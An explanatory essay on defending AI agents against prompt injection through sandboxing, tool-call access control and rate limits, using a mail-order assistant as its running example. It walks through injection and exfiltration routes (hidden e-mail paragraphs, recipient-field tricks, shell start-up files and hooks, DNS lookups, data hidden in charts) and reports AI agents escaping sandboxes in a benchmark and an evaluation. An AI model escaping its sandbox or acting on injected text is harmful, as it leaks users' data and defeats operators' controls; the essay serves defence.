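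Input and output slowed more. The guest performed about 13,000 small disk reads a second on hardware capable of over 340,000, and its network throughput was about 15 gigabits a second, compared with 44 for the host. Those measurements come from a 2020 version, and its developers expected to improve both. Either limit would barely slow a chart script that reads one small file.

gVisor pays mainly for intercepting system calls, which Bogomolov (2023), in *Releasing Systrap*, calls one of its most fundamental performance challenges. Edera, a vendor of a rival product, cites a 2019 study that measured system calls at 2 to 11 times their normal duration. That was before gVisor introduced systrap to speed up interception, so the range is probably too pessimistic now. The slowdown also applies to system calls and not to the whole program, and plotting a few thousand deliveries is mostly arithmetic.

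Speed is a poor reason for running an agent's code in a plain container, because isolating the code often takes little time compared with the model's own work. *Safely run AI-generated code in Cloud Run sandboxes* (Pei and Block, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a service started, ran and stopped 1,000 of Google's hosted sandboxes with an average latency of 500 milliseconds. This figure comes from a product announcement, and other scripts may take longer, but a model often needs several seconds to write the script. NVIDIA likewise says that the overhead of virtual machines is frequently modest compared with the time that model calls take.

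### A shared kernel is a shared risk

Every program on a host depends on the same kernel, so code that takes over the kernel takes over the other programs too. For this reason, before it had Firecracker, Amazon ran different customers' functions in different virtual machines and used containers to separate functions belonging to the same customer.

NVIDIA recommends a full virtual machine for agents and ranks gVisor between that and a shared kernel. gVisor's own documentation makes a stronger case for gVisor, on the grounds that an attacker would have to break both the Sentry and the host's kernel, and that the two share no code. That is an advantage over a container. But the Sentry has to reimplement a large part of Linux, while a virtual machine's boundary is narrower and relies partly on hardware. The same documentation calls virtual machines the "gold standard of workload isolation".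 For a chart script that handles no secrets, either gVisor or a virtual machine is a reasonable choice.

Neither stops side-channel attacks, in which a program infers another program's data from effects such as the timing of the processor's caches. Operators have to address these attacks through the host's settings and hardware. Among other measures, Firecracker's developers advise turning off hyperthreading, which lets two programs share a processor core.

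A sandbox's configuration matters as much as the sandboxing method. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* describes a benchmark by the University of Oxford and the AI Security Institute, a British government body, in which AI agents escaped from containers with well-known configuration faults. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models left an evaluation sandbox and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

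### Files written inside may run outside

A sandbox that lets an agent edit a programmer's files has a weakness that stronger isolation doesn't fix, because programs outside the sandbox later read those files. On many computers the file `.zshrc` contains commands that run whenever the user opens a terminal. If generated code adds a line to it, that line later runs outside the sandbox with the user's full permissions.

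This is why NVIDIA's guidance forbids writes outside the workspace. It also forbids changes to configuration files inside the workspace, because coding agents keep some of their own settings there. These settings can contain hooks, which are commands that the agent program runs at certain moments, often outside the sandbox. An attacker's hook in a shared code repository can also affect everyone who downloads a copy. The guidance therefore doesn't allow the agent to ask for approval to change these files, and the user has to edit them by hand.

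The user may approve other writes outside the workspace, but each approval should cover only one write. Otherwise, a user who allows a harmless change to `.zshrc` may also have allowed a harmful one later. Asking too often is also risky, because people begin to approve requests without reading them.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, blocks sandboxed commands from changing many paths inside the folders where they may otherwise write, including the agent's settings, shell start-up files and Git's hooks. Users can't exempt individual paths and can only switch off the file restrictions altogether. The protection sometimes disrupts ordinary work, as when `git merge` fails because it needs to replace a protected file.

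No list can name every dangerous file. Claude Code lets users exclude commands that don't work in its sandbox, such as `docker compose`, which starts containers described in a project file. Anthropic warns that the agent can then write that file inside the sandbox and run the command outside it. The same problem arises even without an exclusion if a programmer later runs a build script that the agent has changed. Programs outside a sandbox should therefore treat anything that comes out of it as untrusted input, as they do the model's text.

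### Network access and permitted services

Egress control restricts which outside destinations a program may contact. The simplest rule is to allow none, which works for a script that draws a chart from a local file.

If the code does need the network, its traffic can pass through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests to permitted sites and refuses the rest. The sandbox has to make the proxy the only way out. Programs usually find a proxy through environment variables, named settings that a process receives when it starts, but hostile code can ignore them. The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a scoring scheme that TechRadar describes, gives such voluntary arrangements 1 point out of 4 for strength. It gives 4 points to designs in which the protected resource does not exist inside the sandbox, such as a sandbox with no network device. Claude Code on Linux sets the variables,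 but it also runs the command in a network namespace with no connection to the user's network. Hostile code that ignores the variables therefore can't connect to anything outside the sandbox, but neither can harmless tools that can't use a proxy, such as most database drivers.

Looking up a site's address can also leak data. If a program looks up `jane-smith.attacker.example`, the request may reach a name server that the attacker runs, with the data in the name itself. NVIDIA advises limiting such lookups to designated, trusted resolvers. The resolver also needs a list of permitted names, because otherwise it would forward this request too. The proxy should also check which address a permitted name resolves to. Anthropic's proxy refuses names that resolve only to local addresses, which include the one where cloud servers obtain their credentials.

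Code in a sandbox can use a permitted service for anything that service can do. Anthropic gives the example of allowing `github.com`, where an attacker can have an account and receive files. In EchoLeak, a permitted Teams service likewise forwarded a request to the attackers' server. Code can also get past a proxy that checks only the name of the requested site. Some networks serve many sites from the same machines, so code can ask for a permitted site by name and then request a different one inside the encrypted connection. The proxy has to decrypt and inspect the traffic to detect this.

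Sandboxes that ban network access often make an exception for package repositories, but installing a package can run its author's code. NVIDIA recommends allowing installation only from repositories the organisation has validated, and blocking installation from arbitrary web addresses by default.

Local connections can also give sandboxed code a way out. Docker, a program that manages containers, accepts commands through a local connection point called a socket. According to Anthropic, sandboxed code that can use this socket effectively has access to the host.

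The Red Team's tests suggest that these restrictions are worthwhile. Where egress was tightly controlled, the team could not connect directly to the agent's machine and had to work through the agent's chat window, which was slower and less reliable. OpenAI says it restricts its own staff's coding agents in a similar way, allowing expected destinations, blocking some others and requiring approval for unfamiliar ones.

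### Keeping credentials outside

Generated code can print its environment variables with one command, and programs it starts normally inherit them. Developers often put passwords and access keys in these variables to keep them off the disk, which makes sense when only their own code runs in the process. NVIDIA's testers also found keys in command histories, Git repositories and the files where command-line tools store their logins.

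It is safest to keep credentials out of the sandbox altogether. The cloud version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can use secrets during setup, for example to install private packages. The service removes those secrets before the agent starts, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. This doesn't help if the agent itself needs a credential.

In that case, a proxy can add the credential after the request has left the sandbox. Suppose a script needs the company's access key to look up a parcel on `track.parcels.example`. In Claude Code's version of this method, the script receives a meaningless placeholder instead of the key and sends it with the request. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key only if the user has listed the destination host for that key. If code sends the placeholder to any other host, an attacker there receives only the placeholder.

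The proxy must decrypt the request to make the swap, so the user has to turn on a setting that Anthropic still calls experimental. Clients of Amazon's cloud sign each request with the secret key, so the proxy also has to compute a new signature, which it can't do for some kinds of request. When only part of a file is masked and the pattern meant to locate the secret finds nothing, the sandbox by default gives a warning but still lets the command read the real file. Anthropic recommends denying access when the pattern might miss a secret.

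The script can't copy the key, but it can still make any request that the key permits at the listed host. If the parcel company's key also allows delivery address changes, a steered script can redirect parcels, because the proxy will add the credential to those requests. NVIDIA therefore recommends short-lived tokens, valid only for what the current task needs. The choice of host matters too, because a service that repeats request headers in its responses would expose the real key to the script.

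### Limits on resources and disposal after use

A script with no files or network to abuse can still loop forever or fill the memory. Control groups cap processor time and memory, and Firecracker can also cap disk and network traffic for each machine. Agache and colleagues enforce those caps outside the guest because they don't trust the guest to limit itself. A time limit should likewise run outside the sandbox, where the script can't stop the timer. (Spending on model calls needs separate limits.)

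A sandbox has to be discarded after use because a long-lived one collects downloaded packages, cached logins and data from earlier customers, all of which help the next attacker. Reusing a sandbox also lets one job affect another. If the assistant handled all its mail in one environment, a script prompted by an attacker's e-mail could alter the chart library, and the altered library would later run on other customers' data.

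How often to replace a sandbox depends on who shares it. Amazon's Lambda service reuses a virtual machine for many calls of the same customer's function and replaces it after 12 hours at most. The calls run one customer's code, so the main worry is leakage between customers, which separate machines prevent. NVIDIA accepts rebuilding a developer's virtual machine weekly, but also describes sandboxes that exist for a single command. Google's Cloud Run sandboxes are close to the single-command kind. Pei and Block explain that code in them can read the application's installed packages but writes all changes to a temporary layer in memory, which disappears when the sandbox ends. The assistant works on letters from strangers, so it should run every script in a new sandbox.

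### A policy for the chart script

The company can now restrict the chart-drawing step to what it needs. An ordinary program, which the model can't change, first runs the query against the `delivery_stats` view and saves the result as a file. It puts that file and the model's script in a job folder and starts a container with gVisor:

```
docker run --rm --name=chart-4711 \
  --runtime=runsc --network=none --read-only \
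  --user=65534:65534 --cap-drop=ALL \
  --security-opt=no-new-privileges \
  --memory=512m --memory-swap=512m --cpus=1 \
  --tmpfs=/tmp:size=64m --env=MPLCONFIGDIR=/tmp \
  --mount=type=bind,src=/jobs/4711/in,dst=/in,readonly \
  --mount=type=bind,src=/jobs/4711/out,dst=/out \
  chart-python python /in/chart.py
```

`runsc` is gVisor's program for running containers. The script has no network access. It can read its input, write to `/out`, and use 64 MB of temporary space, where the chart library also keeps its settings. The rest of the file system is read-only. The folder mounted at `/out` belongs to the script's user and is on its own small volume, so the script can't fill the server's disk. The script runs as a user without special rights, with one processor core and 512 MB of memory. The command doesn't pass in a database password or mail login. If the container is still running after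 30 seconds, the launching program stops it with `docker kill chart-4711`.

The launching program sets all of these options, and the model supplies only the text of `chart.py`, because a program that can start containers with any options can gain access to the host's files.

After the container exits, the launching program looks for one file, `chart.png`. It checks that the file is not a symbolic link, since a link could lead to a private file on the host, and rejects anything over 5 MB. A second container of the same kind decodes the image and saves it again as a plain PNG, because a malicious image could exploit a bug in the decoder. The program ignores everything else in the folder and deletes the job. Any text that the script printed may go back to the model as an error message, but the model should treat it as untrusted input, because hostile code can print instructions.

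### Defaults in current coding agents

Coding agents have a harder task than the chart step because they have to change real projects and install packages. The table compares the defaults Anthropic documented for Claude Code in October 2026 with those OpenAI documented for Codex in June 2026.

| | Claude Code on the user's computer | Codex on the user's computer | Codex cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until the user turns it on | On | On, in a container that OpenAI runs |
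| Where commands may write | Working folder and a temporary folder | Workspace, including temporary folders | Inside the container |
| What commands may read | Nearly the whole computer, including credential files | Local files, though a profile can deny some | Nothing on the user's computer |
| Network | No site allowed at first; new sites need approval | Off | Off while the agent works, available during setup |
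| Secrets | Readable unless the user lists them | Readable unless a profile denies them | Removed before the agent starts |

The entries for Claude Code below the first row apply only when the sandbox is on. Its rule for reading files is consistent with NVIDIA's three mandatory controls but falls short of NVIDIA's recommendations, which would block reads outside the workspace. A command steered by an attacker can therefore read a login key, but it has no permitted site to send the key to until the user approves one that the attacker can use.

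Claude Code can also run commands outside the sandbox. If the sandbox can't start because a component is missing, commands run without it by default. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may propose running it again outside, and depending on the settings, a person, another model or an existing rule approves the retry. An organisation can prevent this with one setting that makes the program exit when the sandbox is unavailable and another that disables the retry.

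The sandbox is also limited to shell commands and the processes they start. The agent's file-editing and web-fetching tools follow separate permission rules, and hooks and local tool servers run with the user's full access. Anthropic advises users who want one boundary around everything to run the whole agent in a container or in the company's separate sandbox program. NVIDIA recommends the same for any coding agent, for the same reason.

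Codex has changed how it sandboxes code on Linux, but by default it has kept the network off and limited writes to approved folders. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) found that Codex used Landlock to control files and seccomp to block the network. By June 2026 it used seccomp with bubblewrap, which builds sandboxes from namespaces and which Claude Code also uses. For most users the default settings probably matter more than the mechanism, since a sandbox that starts switched off protects only those who know about it.

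### Data that the assistant may send out

A sandbox can't protect data deliberately put inside it if the code can still send something out. NVIDIA's testers found agents whose network restrictions worked as intended, but still got the credentials by persuading the agents to reveal them in the chat. Egress controls didn't block the agents' answers because users were supposed to receive them.

The chart script also has such a channel, because the assistant mails the chart to somebody. Suppose the company put the full orders table in `/in` because the script has no network access. The script could still print fifty addresses on the chart in small type, or encode them in slight changes of colour. The assistant would send the chart as an ordinary PNG, and saving the file again first would not reliably remove the addresses.

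With the `delivery_stats` view, the script can leak only regions and dates. The company can often reduce the data this way, but some tasks need private details, such as printing address labels for the warehouse. Sandbox settings can't determine which customers' records such a job may use or who may receive the result, so the company has to decide both.

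## Giving the model little authority: access control for tool calls

The second view of where the dependable defence lies focuses on the assistant's actions. A table of fifty customers' addresses does no harm while it stays inside the company, but it does if the assistant mails it to a stranger.

On this view, injection in an agent is a problem of authorisation (deciding who may do what), and the model must not take part in that decision. An e-mail that can make a model send the orders can probably also make it treat the action as approved by a manager, so having the model check its own permissions adds little protection.

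OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* sorts the usual mistakes into excessive functionality (tools the job doesn't need), excessive permissions (a tool whose account can do more than the job requires) and excessive autonomy (serious actions that nobody confirms). In its example, an assistant that should only summarise mail uses a plug-in that can also send it, and a malicious e-mail makes the assistant forward private messages. A read-only plug-in or a read-only login would prevent this. So would having the user press "send" on every message, as long as the user reads the messages first.

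Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk on which expert opinion and the record of incidents agree most clearly. Zenity backs the project, so he isn't a neutral judge.

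### Whose permissions the assistant uses

Every tool call runs under some account. The easiest choice for a developer is a service account, a login that belongs to the program rather than a person. The assistant's account might be able to read all orders, send mail and issue refunds, because someone in the company needs each of these at some time. Whoever steers the assistant can then do all three, whichever employee started the job. The orders database can't distinguish between employees, because every request arrives under the same account. OWASP gives the example of a tool that should open only the current user's documents but logs in with an account that can open everyone's.

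With delegated authority, the assistant uses permissions that a particular employee has passed on to it. If a warehouse worker who isn't allowed to see payment details starts the job, the assistant can't see them either. The database itself enforces this limit and records whom the assistant was acting for. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts, because a valid credential may give the agent access to a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there.

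Delegation doesn't solve the confused deputy problem. An employee in customer service may look up any order, so an assistant with her permissions may too, and a stranger can use those permissions through the hidden paragraph. Delegation limits the damage to what the employee's permissions allow, but for most jobs the company has to give the assistant far fewer permissions than she has.

### Scopes and tokens

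Programs usually delegate authority with OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without revealing the password. The assistant sends the employee's browser to an authorisation server, where she logs in and sees the access the assistant is requesting. If she agrees, the server returns a one-time code. The assistant exchanges the code for an access token, which it attaches to each later request.

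The token contains scopes, which are named permissions such as `orders:read` or `mail:send`. If the assistant's token has only `orders:read`, the orders service rejects any request to change an order, whatever the model outputs.

Anyone who copies an ordinary access token can use it, so authorisation servers often issue tokens that expire quickly, which limits how long a thief can use one. A short lifetime doesn't help against a prompt injection that arrives while the token is valid, because then the assistant itself makes the request.

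A token can also be bound to one service, called its audience. If the assistant's parcel-tracking tool is malicious, it may keep the token it receives, but the mail server will reject that token because it was issued for parcel tracking.

### The Model Context Protocol's rules

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard in which a client inside the agent program calls tools offered by a server. The current revision dates from 28 July 2026. The Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 Release Candidate* (2026) describes this revision as the largest since launch and says it brings authorisation closer to ordinary OAuth practice.

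The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how a client obtains permissions. The client first calls the server without a token. The server rejects the call and can specify the scope it requires, such as `files:read`, and the client should then request only that scope. If a later call needs more, the server rejects it and specifies the missing scope, and the client can ask the user to authorise a token that includes it.

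The stronger token should include the old scopes as well as the new ones, so that work in progress doesn't lose its permissions. The assistant's authority therefore tends to grow over a long session. An injected instruction can also trigger a request for more permissions by making the model call a tool that needs them. The user then has to notice that the task doesn't require the extra permissions.

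The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a client to say which server it wants a token for (the token's audience), and requires a server to reject tokens issued for any other. A server that calls a further service must obtain a separate token for it rather than pass on the one it received. Otherwise the second service may trust a token that nobody has checked, and its logs may attribute the request to the wrong program. The document only recommends short token lifetimes.

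A confused deputy can arise even without a language model. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an MCP server that connects many client programs to an outside service but uses one fixed identity for all of them. A user approves that identity once, and the outside service remembers the approval in a browser cookie. An attacker registers a client and sends the user a link. When the user clicks it, the outside service finds the cookie, skips the consent screen, and then sends the login code to the attacker. To prevent this, the MCP server has to ask the user for consent separately for each client.

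These rules have gaps. MCP makes authorisation optional and recommends that servers that run on the user's machine and talk directly to the client take their credentials from the environment, which hostile code can often read. The scopes are also coarse. For example, `mail:send` permits both replying to Ann and sending a table of customers to a stranger.

There is also no settled way for an agent to identify itself. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which consists largely of questions, including whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, and how organisations should issue and revoke an agent's keys. The first question matters for the assistant because an identity created for one ticket could carry permissions for that ticket alone. In its notice,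 NIST (2026) invited comments until 2 April, including on controls against prompt injection. It received more than 600 formal responses and now plans a demonstration project, according to the programme of an industry conference (Identiverse, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*).

### A check that every call has to pass

A scope lets the assistant use the mail server, but a separate check has to decide whether a particular message may go to a particular recipient. In a 1972 study of computer security for the US Air Force, James Anderson described the reference monitor, a component that makes such decisions by checking each access against a policy. He required it to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyse and test thoroughly.

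All three requirements are hard to meet for an agent. To prevent tampering, the company must keep the rules where neither the model nor any code it writes can change them. To make the check unavoidable, the company also needs the sandbox, because otherwise a script could open its own connection to the mail server and bypass the check on `send_mail`. A short program with a list of rules meets the size requirement better than a second language model that judges each call, because nobody can examine all the ways a model might be persuaded.

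The rules should follow the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Every program and user should have only the permissions needed for the job. They also recommended denying access by default and checking every access, which they called complete mediation. OWASP applies complete mediation to agents and says the systems behind the tools should do the checking. A check between the model and its tools can also take into account which ticket the assistant is working on, information the database doesn't have. The database can refuse requests that bypass this check, so the two work well together.

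Refused calls are also useful as warnings. David C of the NCSC expects that attackers will usually have to refine an attack over several attempts, so a log of failed tool calls may expose them before they succeed.

### Four levels of policy for a reply tool

Suppose the assistant opens a ticket from Ann, whose address is `ann@example.com`, and has the tool `send_mail(to, body)`. The company can restrict the assistant's use of the tool at four levels.

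The first is a list of permitted tools. For this kind of ticket, the monitor allows `find_orders` and `send_mail` and refuses everything else. This stops a hidden paragraph from triggering a refund. The fifty addresses still get sent, because `send_mail` is on the list and accepts any recipient.

The second level adds a simple check on the arguments. The company decides that the assistant may write only to existing customers, and a developer looks for a known address in the recipient field:

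```
if not any(address in to for address in customer_emails):
    refuse()
```

The attacker's instructions now tell the model to write to `ann@example.com, eve@attacker.example`. The text contains Ann's address, so it passes the check. The mail program treats the comma as a separator and sends the table to both addresses.

The third level puts the argument into a standard form before checking it:

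```
parsed = getaddresses([to])
if len(parsed) != 1:
    refuse()
recipient = parsed[0][1].lower()
if recipient not in customer_emails:
    refuse()
mail.send(to=recipient, body=body)
```

The program now splits the field into separate addresses, rejects it unless there is exactly one, and compares the whole address with the list. It then sends the mail to the address it checked, not to the original text, so the check and the mail program can't interpret the field differently. File paths need the same treatment for the same reason. But an attacker who has bought something once is also an existing customer, so the monitor will let the assistant send him the table.

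At the fourth level, the assistant no longer has a general tool for sending mail. When a ticket opens, ordinary code creates two functions for that ticket:

```
def tools_for(ticket):
    def find_orders():
        return orders_of(ticket.sender)
    def reply(body):
        mail.send(to=ticket.sender, body=body)
    return [find_orders, reply]
```

Each function is a capability, an unforgeable permission to do one thing to one object. The model can't name a recipient or a customer, because neither function takes such an argument.

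Both functions serve only the person who wrote in, so the most an attacker can obtain is a list of his own orders. If he forges Ann's address, the answer goes to Ann. The program has to ignore any separate reply address in the message, because the sender could set it to his own. An action such as changing a delivery address would need better proof of identity than the sender line of an e-mail.

The model also has to start each ticket with an empty conversation. Otherwise it could copy Bob's address from the previous ticket into its reply to Ann, and neither function would prevent it.

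Capabilities are harder to protect when the tools run on another server, because a capability then typically becomes a string that the client sends back with each call, and someone else might guess or copy it. The Model Context Protocol's guidance recommends using random strings that expire. The server should also record which user each string belongs to and reject it from anyone else.

### Progent: rules written for each task

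A developer can write two functions for customer tickets by hand, but a general office assistant gets requests that no developer foresaw. For such agents, *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor whose rules change with the task.

A rule in Progent names an effect (allow or forbid), a tool, conditions on the tool's arguments, and a response to a blocked call. The response can be to stop the agent, ask the user or return an error message. Slightly simplified, the rules for Ann's ticket might be:

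```
allow  find_orders  when { customer == "ann@example.com" }
allow  send_mail    when { to == "ann@example.com" }
forbid send_mail    when { body match "[0-9]{16}" }
```

The last rule blocks messages that contain a sixteen-digit card number. Forbid rules take precedence, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. By default it returns an error that gives the reason and repeats the user's request, so the agent can continue the legitimate part of its work.

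A language model writes rules for each task from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted. People can also write general rules that apply to every task and override the task-specific ones.

Those first rules are often too narrow. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks listed in an e-mail from Alice. The agent learns only after reading the e-mail that it has to summarise recent mail and post the summary on Slack, so it then needs permission for more tools. One of the recent e-mails contains an injection to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, which would also need permission for another tool. Both the legitimate request and the malicious one reach the agent as text in an e-mail.

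Progent therefore lets the model propose changes but decides mechanically what kind of change each one is. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that a policy *P* allows. A change from *P* to *P*′ is a narrowing if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

and otherwise an expansion. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a logical formula, looks for a call that *P*′ allows and *P* doesn't. If there is none, Progent applies the change automatically. If there is one, the change needs approval, which can come from a person or from a setting chosen in advance. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only shrink, even if an injection has completely fooled the model that writes the rules.

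With GPT-4o as both the agent and the author of the rules, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo. On ASB, a second benchmark of injected instructions that covers ten kinds of agent, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Rules written by people with more knowledge of the tools reduced the attack success rate on ASB to zero.

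These results show mainly that GPT-4o wrote sensible rules. The solver's guarantee did not produce them, because Shi and colleagues configured the system to approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. On AgentDojo, GPT-4o's initial rules, without later changes, reduced the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, the rate was zero, but the experiment assumed a reviewer who would always reject a malicious recipient and never allow unrestricted payments. Only 6% of the changes were expansions, so reviewing them might be bearable in practice.

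Both benchmarks use fixed attacks. Shi and colleagues also tried three attacks that took Progent into account, including text that told the rule-writing model to permit every tool and an automated search for effective injections. These raised the attack success rate only marginally, but Progent's developers designed the attacks themselves, which is a weaker test than attacks by outsiders.

Progent also shows how hard it is to ensure that every tool call is checked. Users can run it as a proxy in front of an existing agent without changing the agent's code, but the proxy doesn't intercept calls to tools built into the agent. Developers can cover those calls too by adding Progent to the agent's code.

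*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that writing policies is error-prone. This problem has no technical fix, because a monitor enforces mistaken rules too. The paper also warns that malicious tool results may lead the update mechanism to relax the rules. The solver prevents this only if whoever approves expansions refuses the bad ones.

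### Labels instead of a policy for each task

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) criticises Progent and similar systems for examining each tool call on its own, even though some attacks develop over several rounds of conversation or pass through several agents. Suppose the mail assistant can't issue refunds but can send requests to a second agent that can. An injection in an e-mail could make the first agent ask the second for a refund. The second agent would be the confused deputy, since it would see only a request from another agent.

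Their system, SEAgent, uses mandatory access control, in which the operator sets rules that the agents can't change. The operator gives each agent, tool and database fixed labels. SEAgent records how information moves between them and compares the path with the policy, which can allow an action, block it or ask the user. The mail-order company might label the inbox as untrusted, the orders as private and the mail tool as external, and require approval whenever one job passes through all three. (Labels on individual pieces of data allow finer distinctions.)

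This takes less work than writing rules for each request, because the operator labels a tool once. But a general rule about paths is cruder. It treats answering Ann's question the same as stealing the fifty addresses, because both pass through the inbox, the orders and the mail tool.

Ji and colleagues report a 0% attack success rate for SEAgent on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another set of injection tests. They measured usefulness on two different benchmarks, where SEAgent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent and rarely blocked legitimate work. The two results are hard to combine because a policy strict enough to stop every attack on AgentDojo might also stop some of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks. Their design also assumes that the tools are trustworthy.

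### Two rules of thumb

Few companies will build a system like either of these, but two simpler rules help a developer decide how much authority to give an agent.

The first rule, which David C passes on, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An injection then gains the attacker nothing, because he could already do anything his text persuades the model to do. Ji and colleagues describe a smart home in which guests can leave messages but only the owner can open the front door. They report that a guest's instructions could make an agent open the door even when its model had special training against injection. Under the rule, an agent reading a guest's message couldn't open the door, however persuasive the message was.

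If the model has read text from several people, it should keep only the permissions that all of them share. A model that reads letters from Ann and Bob together would keep almost no permissions, which is another reason to handle each ticket separately. The charts are still possible if that job reads no text from strangers. The `delivery_stats` view contains no such text as long as customers pick their region from a fixed list rather than typing it.

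The second rule is Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Until somebody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

Meta reasons that the worst attacks need all three properties. Stealing an inbox, for example, requires a malicious e-mail, access to the other messages and a way to send them out. An e-mail agent can avoid this by reading only mail from trusted senders, by having no access to private data, or by sending only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should require a person's approval or another reliable check.

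An agent can change from one pair of properties to another during its work if the switch prevents an attack from being completed. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the web without access to anything private, then permanently loses its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. It may have read an injection by then, but it can no longer send anything out.

The two rules give different results for Ann's ticket. The assistant reads a stranger's e-mail, looks up private data and sends a reply outside the company, so it has all three properties in Meta's rule and would need supervision. Under the first rule, it can work alone because the private data belongs to the person who receives the reply. The first rule fits this case better, but the company can follow it only if it knows who wrote each text and what that person may do. Meta's rule doesn't require this knowledge,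 so it is easier to apply to an agent that reads the open web. Meta presents its rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that a design that satisfies it can still fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

### When the permitted action is the attack

Suppose the assistant may refund up to fifty euros for lost parcels, and Ann writes that hers never came. She may be telling the truth, or her e-mail may contain a hidden paragraph that makes the model record a delivered parcel as lost. In both cases, the assistant makes the same call:

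```
issue_refund(order_id="20938841", amount_cents=1200, reason="lost")
```

Access control allows the refund because the order is Ann's, the amount is right and the reason is on the list. It determines whether an action is allowed, but not who wanted it. Here the permission that covers the employee's refunds for lost parcels also covers the twelve euros the attacker wants.

Shi and colleagues put such attacks outside Progent's scope. They also removed two of AgentDojo's travel tasks, in which an injection makes the agent choose a different but legitimate hotel. They argue that someone who controls the source of the information could simply change it, and that even a person couldn't tell. This is fair if the attacker controls the hotel's whole listing, but less convincing if he controls only one review among many, since a person would normally give one odd review little weight.

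Defenders of access control reply that the permission was too broad. The company could replace `issue_refund` with a function that takes no reason from the model, looks up the parcel in the carrier's records and pays only if the carrier reports it lost. The hidden paragraph then couldn't influence whether the refund is paid. This narrows the tool in the same way as replacing a general mail tool with a reply function, and it works well where the company has a reliable record to consult.

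The drawback is that somebody has to define the right permissions for every task, which is difficult. Ji and colleagues count any action outside the smallest set needed to fulfil the user's request as privilege escalation, but they concede that this set may not be known in advance. "Refund Ann's lost parcel" implies a clear list of actions, but "sort out this morning's complaints" doesn't. Rules that are too narrow for the second request would stop the assistant from finishing the work, while rules broad enough to cover every complaint that might arrive would probably also allow something an attacker wants.

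A company with ten kinds of ticket can write and test a policy for each. If an assistant accepts any request, a language model has to write the policies, as in Progent. Access decisions then depend on a model's output again, although the model writes its first policy from the employee's request alone, before it processes any mail from strangers.

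## Limiting how much and how fast: rate limits, quotas and budgets

However carefully the company writes its permissions, the assistant will sometimes do what an attacker wants, such as refunding a parcel that did arrive. Limits on quantity reduce the damage when this happens. If the assistant can issue at most ten refunds a day, an injection can't make it issue a thousand in a day, even if nobody recognises the fraudulent ones. The limit also gives people time to react. Without it, the assistant could pay out a thousand refunds before anyone had read an alert. At ten a day, that would take more than three months, and somebody would probably check the accounts before then.

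### The token bucket

The usual way to limit a rate is a token bucket. Its tokens have nothing to do with the ones a language model reads, so "permits" is a clearer word for them. The bucket holds at most *b* permits and gains *r* permits an hour until it is full. Each action uses up one permit, and an action has to wait, or fails, when none is left:

```
def take(bucket, now):
    gained = bucket.rate * (now - bucket.updated)
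    bucket.level = min(bucket.capacity, bucket.level + gained)
    bucket.updated = now
    if bucket.level < 1:
        return False
    bucket.level -= 1
    return True
```

Suppose the bucket for outgoing e-mail holds *b* = 5 permits and gains *r* = 10 an hour. When the bucket is full, the assistant can send five e-mails immediately and then one every six minutes. In any period of *T* hours it can send at most *b* + *rT* e-mails, because the bucket starts with at most *b* permits and gains at most *rT*. If an injection succeeds while the bucket is full and an employee notices three hours later, the assistant has sent at most 5 + 10 × 3 = 35 e-mails in that time.

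Multiplying by the worst loss per action, *m*, gives a bound on the total:

loss ≤ *m* (*b* + *rT*)

With 35 e-mails, the attacker gets the orders of at most 35 customers if each e-mail can contain only one customer's orders, but up to 1,750 if each can contain a table of fifty customers' orders. Limiting the number of e-mails is therefore much less effective without a limit on what each one may contain.

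The bound also depends on how soon somebody notices the misuse. If it starts on Friday evening and nobody notices for 60 hours, the same bucket allows 605 e-mails. A second bucket that holds 60 permits and gains 60 a day would reduce this to 210 if every e-mail needed a permit from both buckets.

A counter that resets every hour is simpler but weaker. With a limit of ten an hour, it allows ten e-mails at 10:59 and ten more at 11:00.

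### What to count, and for whom

The bucket works for anything a program can count, and each unit misses something.

| What the program counts | What the limit restrains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to the application | Floods of messages | One request can start hundreds of tool calls |
| Model tokens | Very long inputs and answers | A short answer can do great harm |
| Money | The bill | Billing data may arrive late |
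| Calls to one tool | Repeated refunds or e-mails | One call can be very large |
| Records read | The size of a data theft | A few records may be the valuable ones |
| Distinct recipients | Spam and widely scattered leaks | One recipient can receive everything |
| Steps in the agent's loop | Endless loops | Each step can be expensive |
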